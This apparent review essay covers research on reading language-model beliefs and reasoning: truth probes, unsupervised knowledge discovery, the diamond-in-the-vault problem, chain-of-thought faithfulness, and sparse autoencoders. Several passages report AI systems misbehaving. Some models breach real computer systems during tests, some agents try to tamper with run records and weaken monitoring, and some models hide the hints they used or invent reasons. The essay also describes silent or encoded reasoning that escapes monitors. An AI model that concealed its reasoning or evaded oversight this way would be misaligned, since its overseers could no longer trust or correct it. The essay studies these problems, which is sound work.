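*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes criteria for when something inside a model counts as a belief. It first argues that a model trained to predict the next word could still have beliefs, because keeping track of the truth might help it predict text. Evolution similarly rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, and keeping track of the truth helped them do it. The common argument that models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it.

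Their proposal has four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy.** The representation should mostly mark true sentences as true, at least on subjects where we expect the model to know the answer. Otherwise, it couldn't help explain why the model performs so well. The weakness of this condition is that researchers can test it only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were over 80% accurate on sentences about common facts, but the set had no negated sentences like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

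**Coherence.** If the representation marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference. Researchers can check this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer can't be confident that it is both even and odd. Passing this test doesn't show that the representation tracks the model's own beliefs, because many other things are coherent too, including what most Westerners believe.

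**Uniformity** requires one decoding method to work for cities, arithmetic and job candidates alike. Otherwise, researchers couldn't use it on subjects where they don't already know the answer. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, since the direction that separated true from false sentences differed between plain and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat the condition as pragmatic. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would in some sense have beliefs, but no single representation of truth for a probe to find.

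The model should use the representation to guide what it does, as it would a belief. Suppose a model advises people to take an umbrella in the rain. If a researcher alters the activation to mark "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, the advice should get worse. This is hard to test because the effect of a belief also depends on the model's goals. For example, true beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one achieve their goals, but the two models say very different things.

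### Finding truth without labels

Researchers who want to know what a model believes about difficult questions can't train a probe on the answers, because they don't know the answers themselves. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to identify a model's beliefs by requiring only that they be coherent.

Their method takes a list of yes-or-no questions and writes out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the model's activation for each version. The "Yes" activations have something in common because they end in the same word, so the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each, and does the same for "No". It then trains a probe that turns each activation into a probability that the answer is correct.

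Call the two probabilities p(yes) and p(no). Training minimises the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the questions:

penalty = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is needed because a probe could make the first zero by giving 0.5 to everything.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Penalty |
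|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe never sees a correct answer, but it averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead a model called UnifiedQA by first showing it questions with wrong answers. The accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 82%. The model seemed to know answers that it didn't give. However, they noticed that questions with right answers had much the same effect on the models, so the added questions may have affected the models by being unusual rather than by encouraging false answers.

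*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested this method and Azaria and Mitchell's, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) then proved that the penalty has no special connection to knowledge. A probe can meet the method's standard perfectly while tracking any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If the probe gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for one group, and the opposite for the other, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the penalty is zero.

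The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might still not find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a set of film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, 50%. Many of them had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

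In a more realistic test, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In another test, the prompt didn't give Alice's opinion on the item but said that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would have given about companies and the correct answer about everything else. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

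Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text, and all of those sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own. They also caution that the probe in their first Alice experiment may have detected only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

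### What newer probes detect

Work from 2026 has made these tests much harder. To define what a role-playing model "really" believes, Von Klinski and colleagues used its default belief, meaning what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They asked each question five times and discarded it if the assistant's answers disagreed with the accepted facts. They acknowledge that they chose this standard for safety reasons, since a false answer exposes a user to the same misinformation whether or not the model was in character.

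They then tested probes from earlier research on pairs of true and false answers. In the easier version, the true answer followed the assistant prompt and the false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the harder version, both answers followed the character prompt. A further test paired true answers that broke an instruction with false answers that followed it. When the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the true answer was "(13)" and the false one was "[11]".

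The scores below are for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

| How researchers trained the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| On instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
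| On the model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| On true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| On simple facts, with some instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first two probes seem to have relied heavily on the prompt or on whether the model was following instructions. The third worked with the characters but got nearly every pair backwards when the correct answer broke an instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the last probe themselves, partly on cases in which the system prompt required a wrong answer, so its perfect score on the last test is unsurprising. Its score under the character prompt is more impressive, because the training included no characters of this kind. While a model is writing as a flat-earther, its activations still separate what the assistant would call true from what it would call false.

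This is some of the best evidence so far that a model has a view of simple facts that stays the same when the model changes character. But it is evidence only about what researchers can decode. To meet the condition of use, they would also have to alter the direction and see whether the model's answers changed. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones but only 0.17 under the character prompts, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know why.

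A model told to lie may also be a poor stand-in for one that has learned to. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked for those beliefs in their chains of thought. *Did you lie?* reports that this check was needed because most existing models trained for such tests didn't verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. Across 31 open-weight models, four lie detectors were better at catching instructed lies in more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the chain of thought scored 82% (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

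Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because models can deceive people without saying anything false, as Berger (2026) shows in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*.

### The diamond in the vault

Von Klinski and colleagues could mark every answer because they already knew the facts. The most important readings may be about information that a model has and people don't, which people couldn't check in the same way. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, described this problem.

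The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the camera, but a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. To forecast well, the predictor may have to represent the theft as well as the picture. The owners therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's activations.

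They can only train the reporter on cases where they know the answer. At least two different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond. The other works out what a person watching the camera would believe.

| Case | Camera shows | Reporter that translates | Reporter that imitates a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
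| A thief takes the diamond openly | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief leaves a picture in front of the lens | Diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the third case, so collecting more examples of the first two won't show the owners which one they have trained. If the owners included the third case without realising a theft had happened, they would label it "Yes" and reward the wrong reporter. They could stage thefts and label those correctly, but this helps only with tricks they can think of.

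The report looks for the worst case in which each proposed solution would fail. For example, the owners could favour reporters that need little computation, on the theory that imitating a person takes more computation than translating. That fails if the predictor represents the world so differently from us that translating takes even more. Burns and colleagues regard this as a worst-case theoretical problem and present their own work as an attempt to make practical progress with existing models.

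A probe that reports Alice's opinion is a small example of this problem, because it is much like a reporter that imitates a person. The newer probes are still open to the problem. Von Klinski and colleagues showed that theirs doesn't follow a flat-earther's beliefs, but they discarded every question on which the assistant disagreed with accepted fact. Their test therefore can't distinguish a probe for what the model takes to be true from one for what a well-informed person would say. For most purposes the difference doesn't matter, but it does when a model knows more than the people checking it.

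### Inner states or the best overall account

Researchers who search for a truth direction assume that a belief is a state inside the model, which a good enough tool could find. Many philosophers reject this assumption even for people. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett developed different forms of interpretationism, the view that having a belief consists in behaving in ways that make the most sense if we ascribe that belief. Dennett gives the example of a chess program that a rival program's designer criticised for thinking "it should get its queen out early". The description is true and useful, even though no line of the program states this rule.

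Davidson held that an interpreter must assume that a speaker is mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. Without this assumption, the interpreter could not begin to work out what the speaker's words mean. Herrmann and Levinstein draw their criteria of accuracy and coherence partly from this tradition, but admit that their uniformity criterion goes against its spirit. They look inside models anyway because they thought that models' behaviour gave an interpreter too little evidence, writing in 2024 that models don't plan over long periods. This reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks with tools.

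The two views differ about how definite a reading can be. Suppose a developer asks a model whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, in 100 different wordings, and it answers "no" 55 times and "yes" 45 times. If beliefs are inner states, the model might still have a definite belief that it expresses unreliably, and a probe could find it. An interpretationist would say that the model most likely has no settled belief about the drug. On this view, a probe output of "safe, 90%" would measure something real in the activations, but not a hidden belief. If the model had answered "no" 98 times, and had also declined to recommend the drug when acting as a pharmacist's assistant, both views would probably imply that it believes the drug is unsafe.

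Chalmers combines two kinds of theory about what a state represents. One holds that a state represents whatever normally causes it, and the other that it represents whatever it leads the system to do. The first works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, while the second often leaves several interpretations open. Chalmers also draws on a 1974 proposal by the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and trying to work out from them what Karl believes and wants. Lewis didn't regard this as a real-life task, because nobody has such knowledge of a person, but developers have something close to it for a language model.

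Even complete knowledge of a model's internals might not be enough to determine what it is thinking about. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where the clear liquid in the lakes is a chemical other than H₂O. A person there could be in the same internal state as someone on Earth who is thinking about water, and yet be thinking about the other liquid. On this view, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Chalmers answers that we can instead describe the thought as being about "the clear liquid around here", which is usually good enough to predict what the thinker will do.

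A recent investigation shows how unclear a model's beliefs can be. In 2026 Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after the people running the tests had told them that they were in a simulation. Pierucci and colleagues recount that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, even as contrary evidence accumulated. If that belief explained the attacks, making it obvious that the systems were real should have stopped them, but it didn't reliably do so. Anthropic's readings of the models' internals gave weak evidence that some of their statements expressed more confidence than their internal states did. The company revised its first account of the incident and warned against inferring what Claude "believed" from what it wrote. The model may have secretly known that the systems were real, or nothing in it may have settled the matter. An interpretationist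 would say that there may be no more definite answer about what it believed.

### Concepts without human words

A model could also be representing something definite that nobody can put into words. Pierucci and colleagues argue that models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. They imagine, for example, a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule and a late branch that changes the result of a program. We might label it "an expectation that turns out to be wrong", but the model could be grouping these cases by something more specific.

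They support the idea by counting possible distinctions. A network with just three on-off neurons has 8 possible states, which can be divided into two groups in 2⁸, or 256, ways. A realistic model has vastly more possible distinctions than people could ever describe. But they acknowledge that nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary and useless to a model. The argument shows that a model could have concepts we lack, but it gives little reason to expect them in a network trained mostly on human writing.

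Their point about research methods is stronger. Researchers train most probes on examples labelled by people, so they look only for concepts that people already have. Sparse autoencoders don't start from labels, but their results are harder to interpret. According to Chalmers, when researchers used Claude to interpret the features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, it could interpret just under half of them. The rest may include concepts foreign to us, but they may equally be noise or familiar concepts that the method split up badly.

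Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for patterns that recur across many contexts and consistently change the model's behaviour when researchers alter them, but that no one has managed to describe. They haven't found one yet, and all the examples in their paper are hypothetical. If researchers did find such a pattern, they could track it, suppress it and learn which inputs trigger it. Premise 1 would then be true of the model and premise 3 false, because a developer could know exactly when the model was having a certain thought without being able to say what the thought was.

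## Whether a model's written reasoning reports its computation

Premise 2 is that a model's own words are not enough to establish what it is thinking. If developers could trust a model's chain of thought, they would have little reason to decode its activations.

A chain of thought is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer. No text could match every detail of a forward pass, so researchers usually ask whether it mentions the causes that changed the answer, and whether the model used the method it describes. A model can fail either test without intending to deceive. Suppose a company's assistant refuses a refund and writes that it checked the order date against a 30-day limit. If it would have approved the same request from a politer customer, it has left out the effect of the customer's tone. If it never compared the dates, and refused because most such requests arrive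 late, it has described a method it didn't use.

### Causes that go unmentioned

Researchers can't list everything that influenced an answer, but they can add an influence themselves and check whether the model mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 this way. In one test, a model saw example questions whose correct answer was always option A, and then tended to pick A for new questions. Such influences lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned them. For example, when asked whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible, a model normally said yes, because Rooney plays soccer. After it saw the all-A examples, and with "implausible" as option A, it said no and argued that "the eighteen" probably came from golf or American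 football.

Those models predate the ones trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would include that.

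Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training on correct answers improved disclosure modestly, then the gains levelled off. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where a hint led to an unearned reward, the models learned to use the hint, but in most of these settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

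At rates like these, a company learns little when a model doesn't mention a hint. Suppose hints change 30% of a model's answers, and the model never reports using a hint it didn't use. If it reports 25% of the hints it uses, then when its chain of thought mentions no hint, the chance that a hint changed the answer falls only from 30% to about 24%. If it reports 90%, the chance falls to about 4%.

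Some newer models disclose the hints they use nearly 90% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The models disclosed the hint in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of their cases, and a model's family and training predicted its disclosure rate better than its size did. Models least often disclosed hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to a user's opinion (53.9%). A keyword count found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

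These percentages are less exact than they look, because a model can mention a hint without saying that it relied on it, and someone has to decide whether that counts. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Disclosure also depends heavily on the hint. In a study by Cornish and Rogers, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A company therefore couldn't use a single percentage to predict how often its assistant will mention the real reason for refusing a refund.

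### Methods that the model didn't use

To tell whether a model has made up the method it describes, researchers need to know the method it used. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59 without writing any working. The paper uses attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another. One group of features estimates the sum at about 92. Another determines that the sum must end in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, the two groups give 95.

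When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method schools teach, and the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They think the model learned to describe addition from human descriptions but had to learn for itself how to add in a single forward pass, so its description didn't have to match its method.

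The model gave this explanation after answering. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, later forward passes could have used those tokens, and the same words might have described fairly accurately how it got the answer.

Writing the steps before the answer doesn't guarantee that they match the model's computation. In another case from the same paper, a user asks for 5 × cos(23,423), rounded down to a whole number, and mentions having got 4 by hand. The model writes that the cosine is 0.8, multiplies it by 5 and confirms the user's answer. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. The researchers traced the 0.8 back to the user's 4. The model had worked backwards from 4 to find the cosine it needed, but it wrote the steps in the usual order, which left out the influence of the user's answer and described a method it hadn't used.

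*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasoning a model writes before an answer with the explanation it gives afterwards. The researchers asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where Einstein almost always appeared. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, saying that it must avoid Einstein because he is human and it hates humans. In other runs, they inserted a milder reason, that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name.

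The table gives averages over 50 such lists. The "expected name" is the item, like Einstein, that normally appears.

| Model | Lists with the expected name, before | After the extreme reason | Admitted the extreme reason | Admitted the milder reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

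The fall in the second column is good evidence that written reasoning affects answers. But when Hao and colleagues asked why the name was missing, the models usually made up a respectable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. A few replies described the inserted sentence accurately, so at least some of the models still had access to it.

Directions associated with sycophancy and deception were strongly active during the invented explanations, which Hao and colleagues take as a sign of something systematic. This activity is weak evidence that the models were knowingly hiding the reason, because the tests of lie detectors showed that such directions often respond to other features, such as the kind of prompt. The models may also have processed the inserted sentence as foreign, since it is unlike anything they would normally write.

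### Forecasts and the reasoning beside them

The hint experiments use artificial influences, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a more natural case. Its main subject was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict events from news articles. The model reasons in writing, then gives an answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

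The model is overconfident. Only 70% of its forecasts were correct when it gave them a probability of about 93%, and only 44% were correct when it gave them about 75%. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to estimate from the model's activations whether a forecast would be correct. They grouped forecasts by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share that were correct. The average gap was 9.3 percentage points for the model's stated probabilities and 4.4 for the probe's estimates.

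The probe was no better than the stated probabilities at telling correct forecasts from incorrect ones. Both scored about 0.76 on the usual measure, AUC, which is how often a correct forecast outranks an incorrect one (as in the table of lie detectors). The probe was better at turning a similar ranking into realistic percentages, which it had learned to do from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. Someone with the same records could probably get much of the benefit by reading this model's "93%" as about 70%. The probe's more realistic percentages therefore don't show that the model knew its real chances and exaggerated them.

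The probes did add information in other tests. For GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, a probe had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the model's stated confidence. On competition maths, a probe ranked answers better than any alternative, but adjusted stated confidence gave slightly more realistic percentages for one of the two models tested.

Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time to test whether the written reasoning mentions the evidence that affects the forecast. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs on the same prompt. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases.

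The 23% may be too high because the comparison relied on overlapping words and characters, which could miss a small but important change in the argument. Each forecast was also the average of only three runs, so some of the five-point shifts may have been chance. When Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article instead, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

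They also measured how much the reasoning contributes to a forecast. They gave a 32-billion-parameter version of the model an empty reasoning section and made it answer at once. On 67% of the main test questions, the model gave the answer it most often reached after reasoning. Its stated confidence was also nearly the same as after reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time.

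This model's written reasoning, then, mostly supports forecasts the model could have made without it. Some of this reasoning may still be faithful, because the model might take similar steps silently when it has no room to write them. But a developer who reads a careful weighing of the evidence can't assume that the forecast depended on the written text.

### How much of the knowledge is hidden?

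Results like these often lead people to claim that models contain information that their output doesn't reveal. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested how much of that information is really hidden. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 problems, each with a set of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half were made invalid by a change such as adding "not". The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored exactly 50%.

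A probe on the model's activations reached an AUC of 0.964, even on kinds of argument missing from the probe's training examples. From this result alone, we might conclude that the model had computed the right answers without reporting them.

Villuri and colleagues then looked at the scores the model gives to "yes" and "no" before it picks one. The difference between these scores is part of the model's output, so measuring it doesn't require looking inside the model, although a company that offers a model to the public may not reveal it. This difference reached an AUC of 0.887 without any training.

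A small example shows how this is possible when every answer is "yes":

| Conclusion | Score for "yes" minus score for "no" | Model's answer | Answer if "yes" requires at least 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Valid | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Valid | 4 | Yes | No |
| Invalid | 5 | Yes | No |
| Invalid | 3 | Yes | No |
| Invalid | 2 | Yes | No |

There are nine ways to pair a valid conclusion with an invalid one. The valid one has the higher score in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. But the model answers "yes" whenever the difference is above zero, which it always is. If we raise the cut-off to 5.5, the model gets five out of six right instead of three.

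In the real experiment, adjusting the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mainly because it shifted the scores back towards zero. When the model could reason in writing, its accuracy reached 90.2%.

Most of the supposedly hidden knowledge was therefore available in the output. The probe's remaining advantage was 0.076 for the smallest model and 0.008 for one with 8 billion parameters. Part of the probe's success also did not depend on logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, presumably because many of the altered conclusions sounded less plausible.

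This weakens one argument for premise 2. Some researchers find that a probe gives better answers than the model and infer that the model is concealing something, but the model may just have a badly placed cut-off. They need to compare the probe with the output scores first. That comparison is simple for a one-word answer but much harder for a long plan or an apology to a customer, where no single pair of scores contains the answer.

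### What models can now do without writing

Chen and colleagues' models could use a hint without mentioning it because picking a letter takes little computation. Models can now solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gives them maths problems and tells them not to write any working. It rates each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

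AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as one of several changes that make models harder to oversee. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that some of these changes are happening "faster than we anticipated". This agrees with what Anthropic and OpenAI reported about Claude Mythos 5.2 and Astra. According to Mills's *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did and that the company didn't intend this.

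The trend will be hard to reverse if it comes from making models better at their basic task. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links silent reasoning to perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training on text can do more without writing out their reasoning. That training is designed to lower perplexity. The blogger draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same relationship and asks the leading companies to publish their perplexity figures.

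OpenAI found that some changes to a model's design also improve silent reasoning. A looped transformer may be one such change. It runs activations through the same layers several times before producing a token, which allows a longer chain of silent steps than a single pass. draganover cites a press report that Astra works this way. OpenAI disputed reporting that a new technique had made Astra's reasoning less transparent.

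Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text may depend on who will read it. During one pre-release test, Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching.

### Why hard tasks still leave a trace

The main argument for continuing to read chains of thought, made by Korbak and colleagues, is that a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes still involves far less work than a week-long plan to break into a computer system. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning or is hard to disguise.

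Some real incidents support this. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work, but their written reasoning made these attempts plain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

Models may also be bad at leaving things out on purpose. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, found that leading models had little control over what their reasoning contained. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content, though they still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI had told the models to omit the content and has no figures on how often they do this unprompted.

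Developers might be able to make chains of thought more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. The method never shows the model a monitor's verdict, which avoids teaching it to fool the monitor. It improved monitoring for all three models whose chains of thought earlier training had made less informative. But a text can predict an answer well without describing how the model reached it, as in the cosine example, where the written steps lead directly to 4.

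The argument from necessity is strongest for long calculations, but many of the thoughts that developers worry about are short. Deciding to tell a customer that a refund is on its way, for example, takes far less reasoning than 40 minutes of competition maths. A model would probably write out a long plan, but it might not write out its reason for adopting that plan. Models can also encode reasoning in text that looks ordinary, as Roger and Greenblatt showed, so a reader may not recognise it.

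Premise 2 is therefore well supported if it means that a model's words aren't enough to establish what it is thinking. The words are still evidence, since the inserted sentences about Einstein changed most of the answers and OpenAI's agents wrote down what they were doing. How often a chain of thought is wrong varies with the model, the task and the kind of thought.

### Comparing a reading with the model's words

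Models don't always describe their computation accurately, which is a good reason to look inside them. But it also means researchers can't rely on the easiest way to check a new method, which is to compare its readings with the model's own account. For 36 + 59, the model's account described carrying the 1, while the attribution graph showed an estimate combined with a last digit, so researchers using this check would have rejected the graph.

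Agreement between a model's written reasoning and a tool's reading of its activations isn't much better as a test. Suppose a refund assistant writes "I should not mention the delay", and a tool reads "hiding a delay" from the next activation. The tool may have detected a plan to hide the delay, or only the sentence the model had just written. A reading is most useful when it reveals something the model hasn't written, but then there is no text to compare it with.

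The researchers in this section's studies could check their results because they knew the right answer from another source. Chen and colleagues planted the hints, Sarfati and colleagues knew how the forecast events turned out, and Villuri and colleagues knew which conclusions were valid. A company that wants to know whether its assistant means to deceive a customer has no such answer to check a reading against. It could alter the activations and see whether the reply changes in the way the reading implies, but it would first need to know which part of the computation to alter.

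## Breaking the computation into features and circuits

Premise 3 is that researchers can decode a model's internals into human terms. The most ambitious way is to split the computation into features, which are parts simple enough to name, and then trace how they affect one another. If this worked on a refund assistant, a researcher could find the features that led it to hide a delay, and would know what to alter to test that finding.

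### Why the parts are hard to find

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the model needs to represent cats, tax law and football. It can give each concept a direction 120 degrees from the other two, so that the dot product of any two directions is −½. Later layers can then read off each concept with a function that turns negative values into zero.

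| Concepts in the text | Dot products with cats, tax law, football | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cats and tax law | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, the model reads it perfectly. When two are present, it finds the right ones at half strength, and when all three are present, their directions cancel and it finds none. Superposition therefore works well for most concepts, because they rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, studies small networks in which it is possible to fully understand how neurons come to mix concepts in this way.

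Researchers can use the same rarity to undo the mixing. If only a few concepts are active at any one token, researchers can look for a large dictionary of directions in which each activation can be written as a combination of just a few entries.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives the ideal version of what training minimises:

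loss = squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction + λ × number of active features

The number λ sets the penalty for each active feature. We can see its effect on the earlier toy activation for a French sentence, (2, 5, 3). The directions were (⅓, ⅔, ⅔) for French and (⅔, ⅓, −⅔) for formal tone, and we now add a third, (−⅔, ⅔, −⅓), for past tense.

| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared distance | Loss if λ = ½ | Loss if λ = 2 |
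|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (6) | (2, 4, 4) | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| French (6), formal (1) | (2⅔, 4⅓, 3⅓) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| French (6), formal (1), past (1) | (2, 5, 3) | 0 | 1.5 | 6 |

When λ is ½, the best description lists all three features. When λ is 2, the best description is just "French", and everything else about the sentence becomes error. The activation is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a setting that the researcher chose. (Counting features makes training awkward because the count changes in jumps, so many sparse autoencoders penalise the total strength of the active features instead.)

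### How a feature gets its label

The autoencoder is trained without labels for concepts such as French or formal tone, so its features have no names. Researchers name each feature by reading passages in which it is active and looking at which words it makes more likely.

Since a dictionary can have millions of features, researchers often use a language model to label them. They give the model some passages that activate a feature and some that don't, and it writes a label explaining the feature. The model then uses the label to estimate how active the feature is in new passages. The label's score is how well the ranking of passages by estimated activity matches their ranking by actual activity.

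An average of these scores can be misleading. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case in which the average would be excellent because nearly every feature stands for a specific pair of words, yet a handful of features that nobody can interpret account for almost all of the reconstructed activation. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

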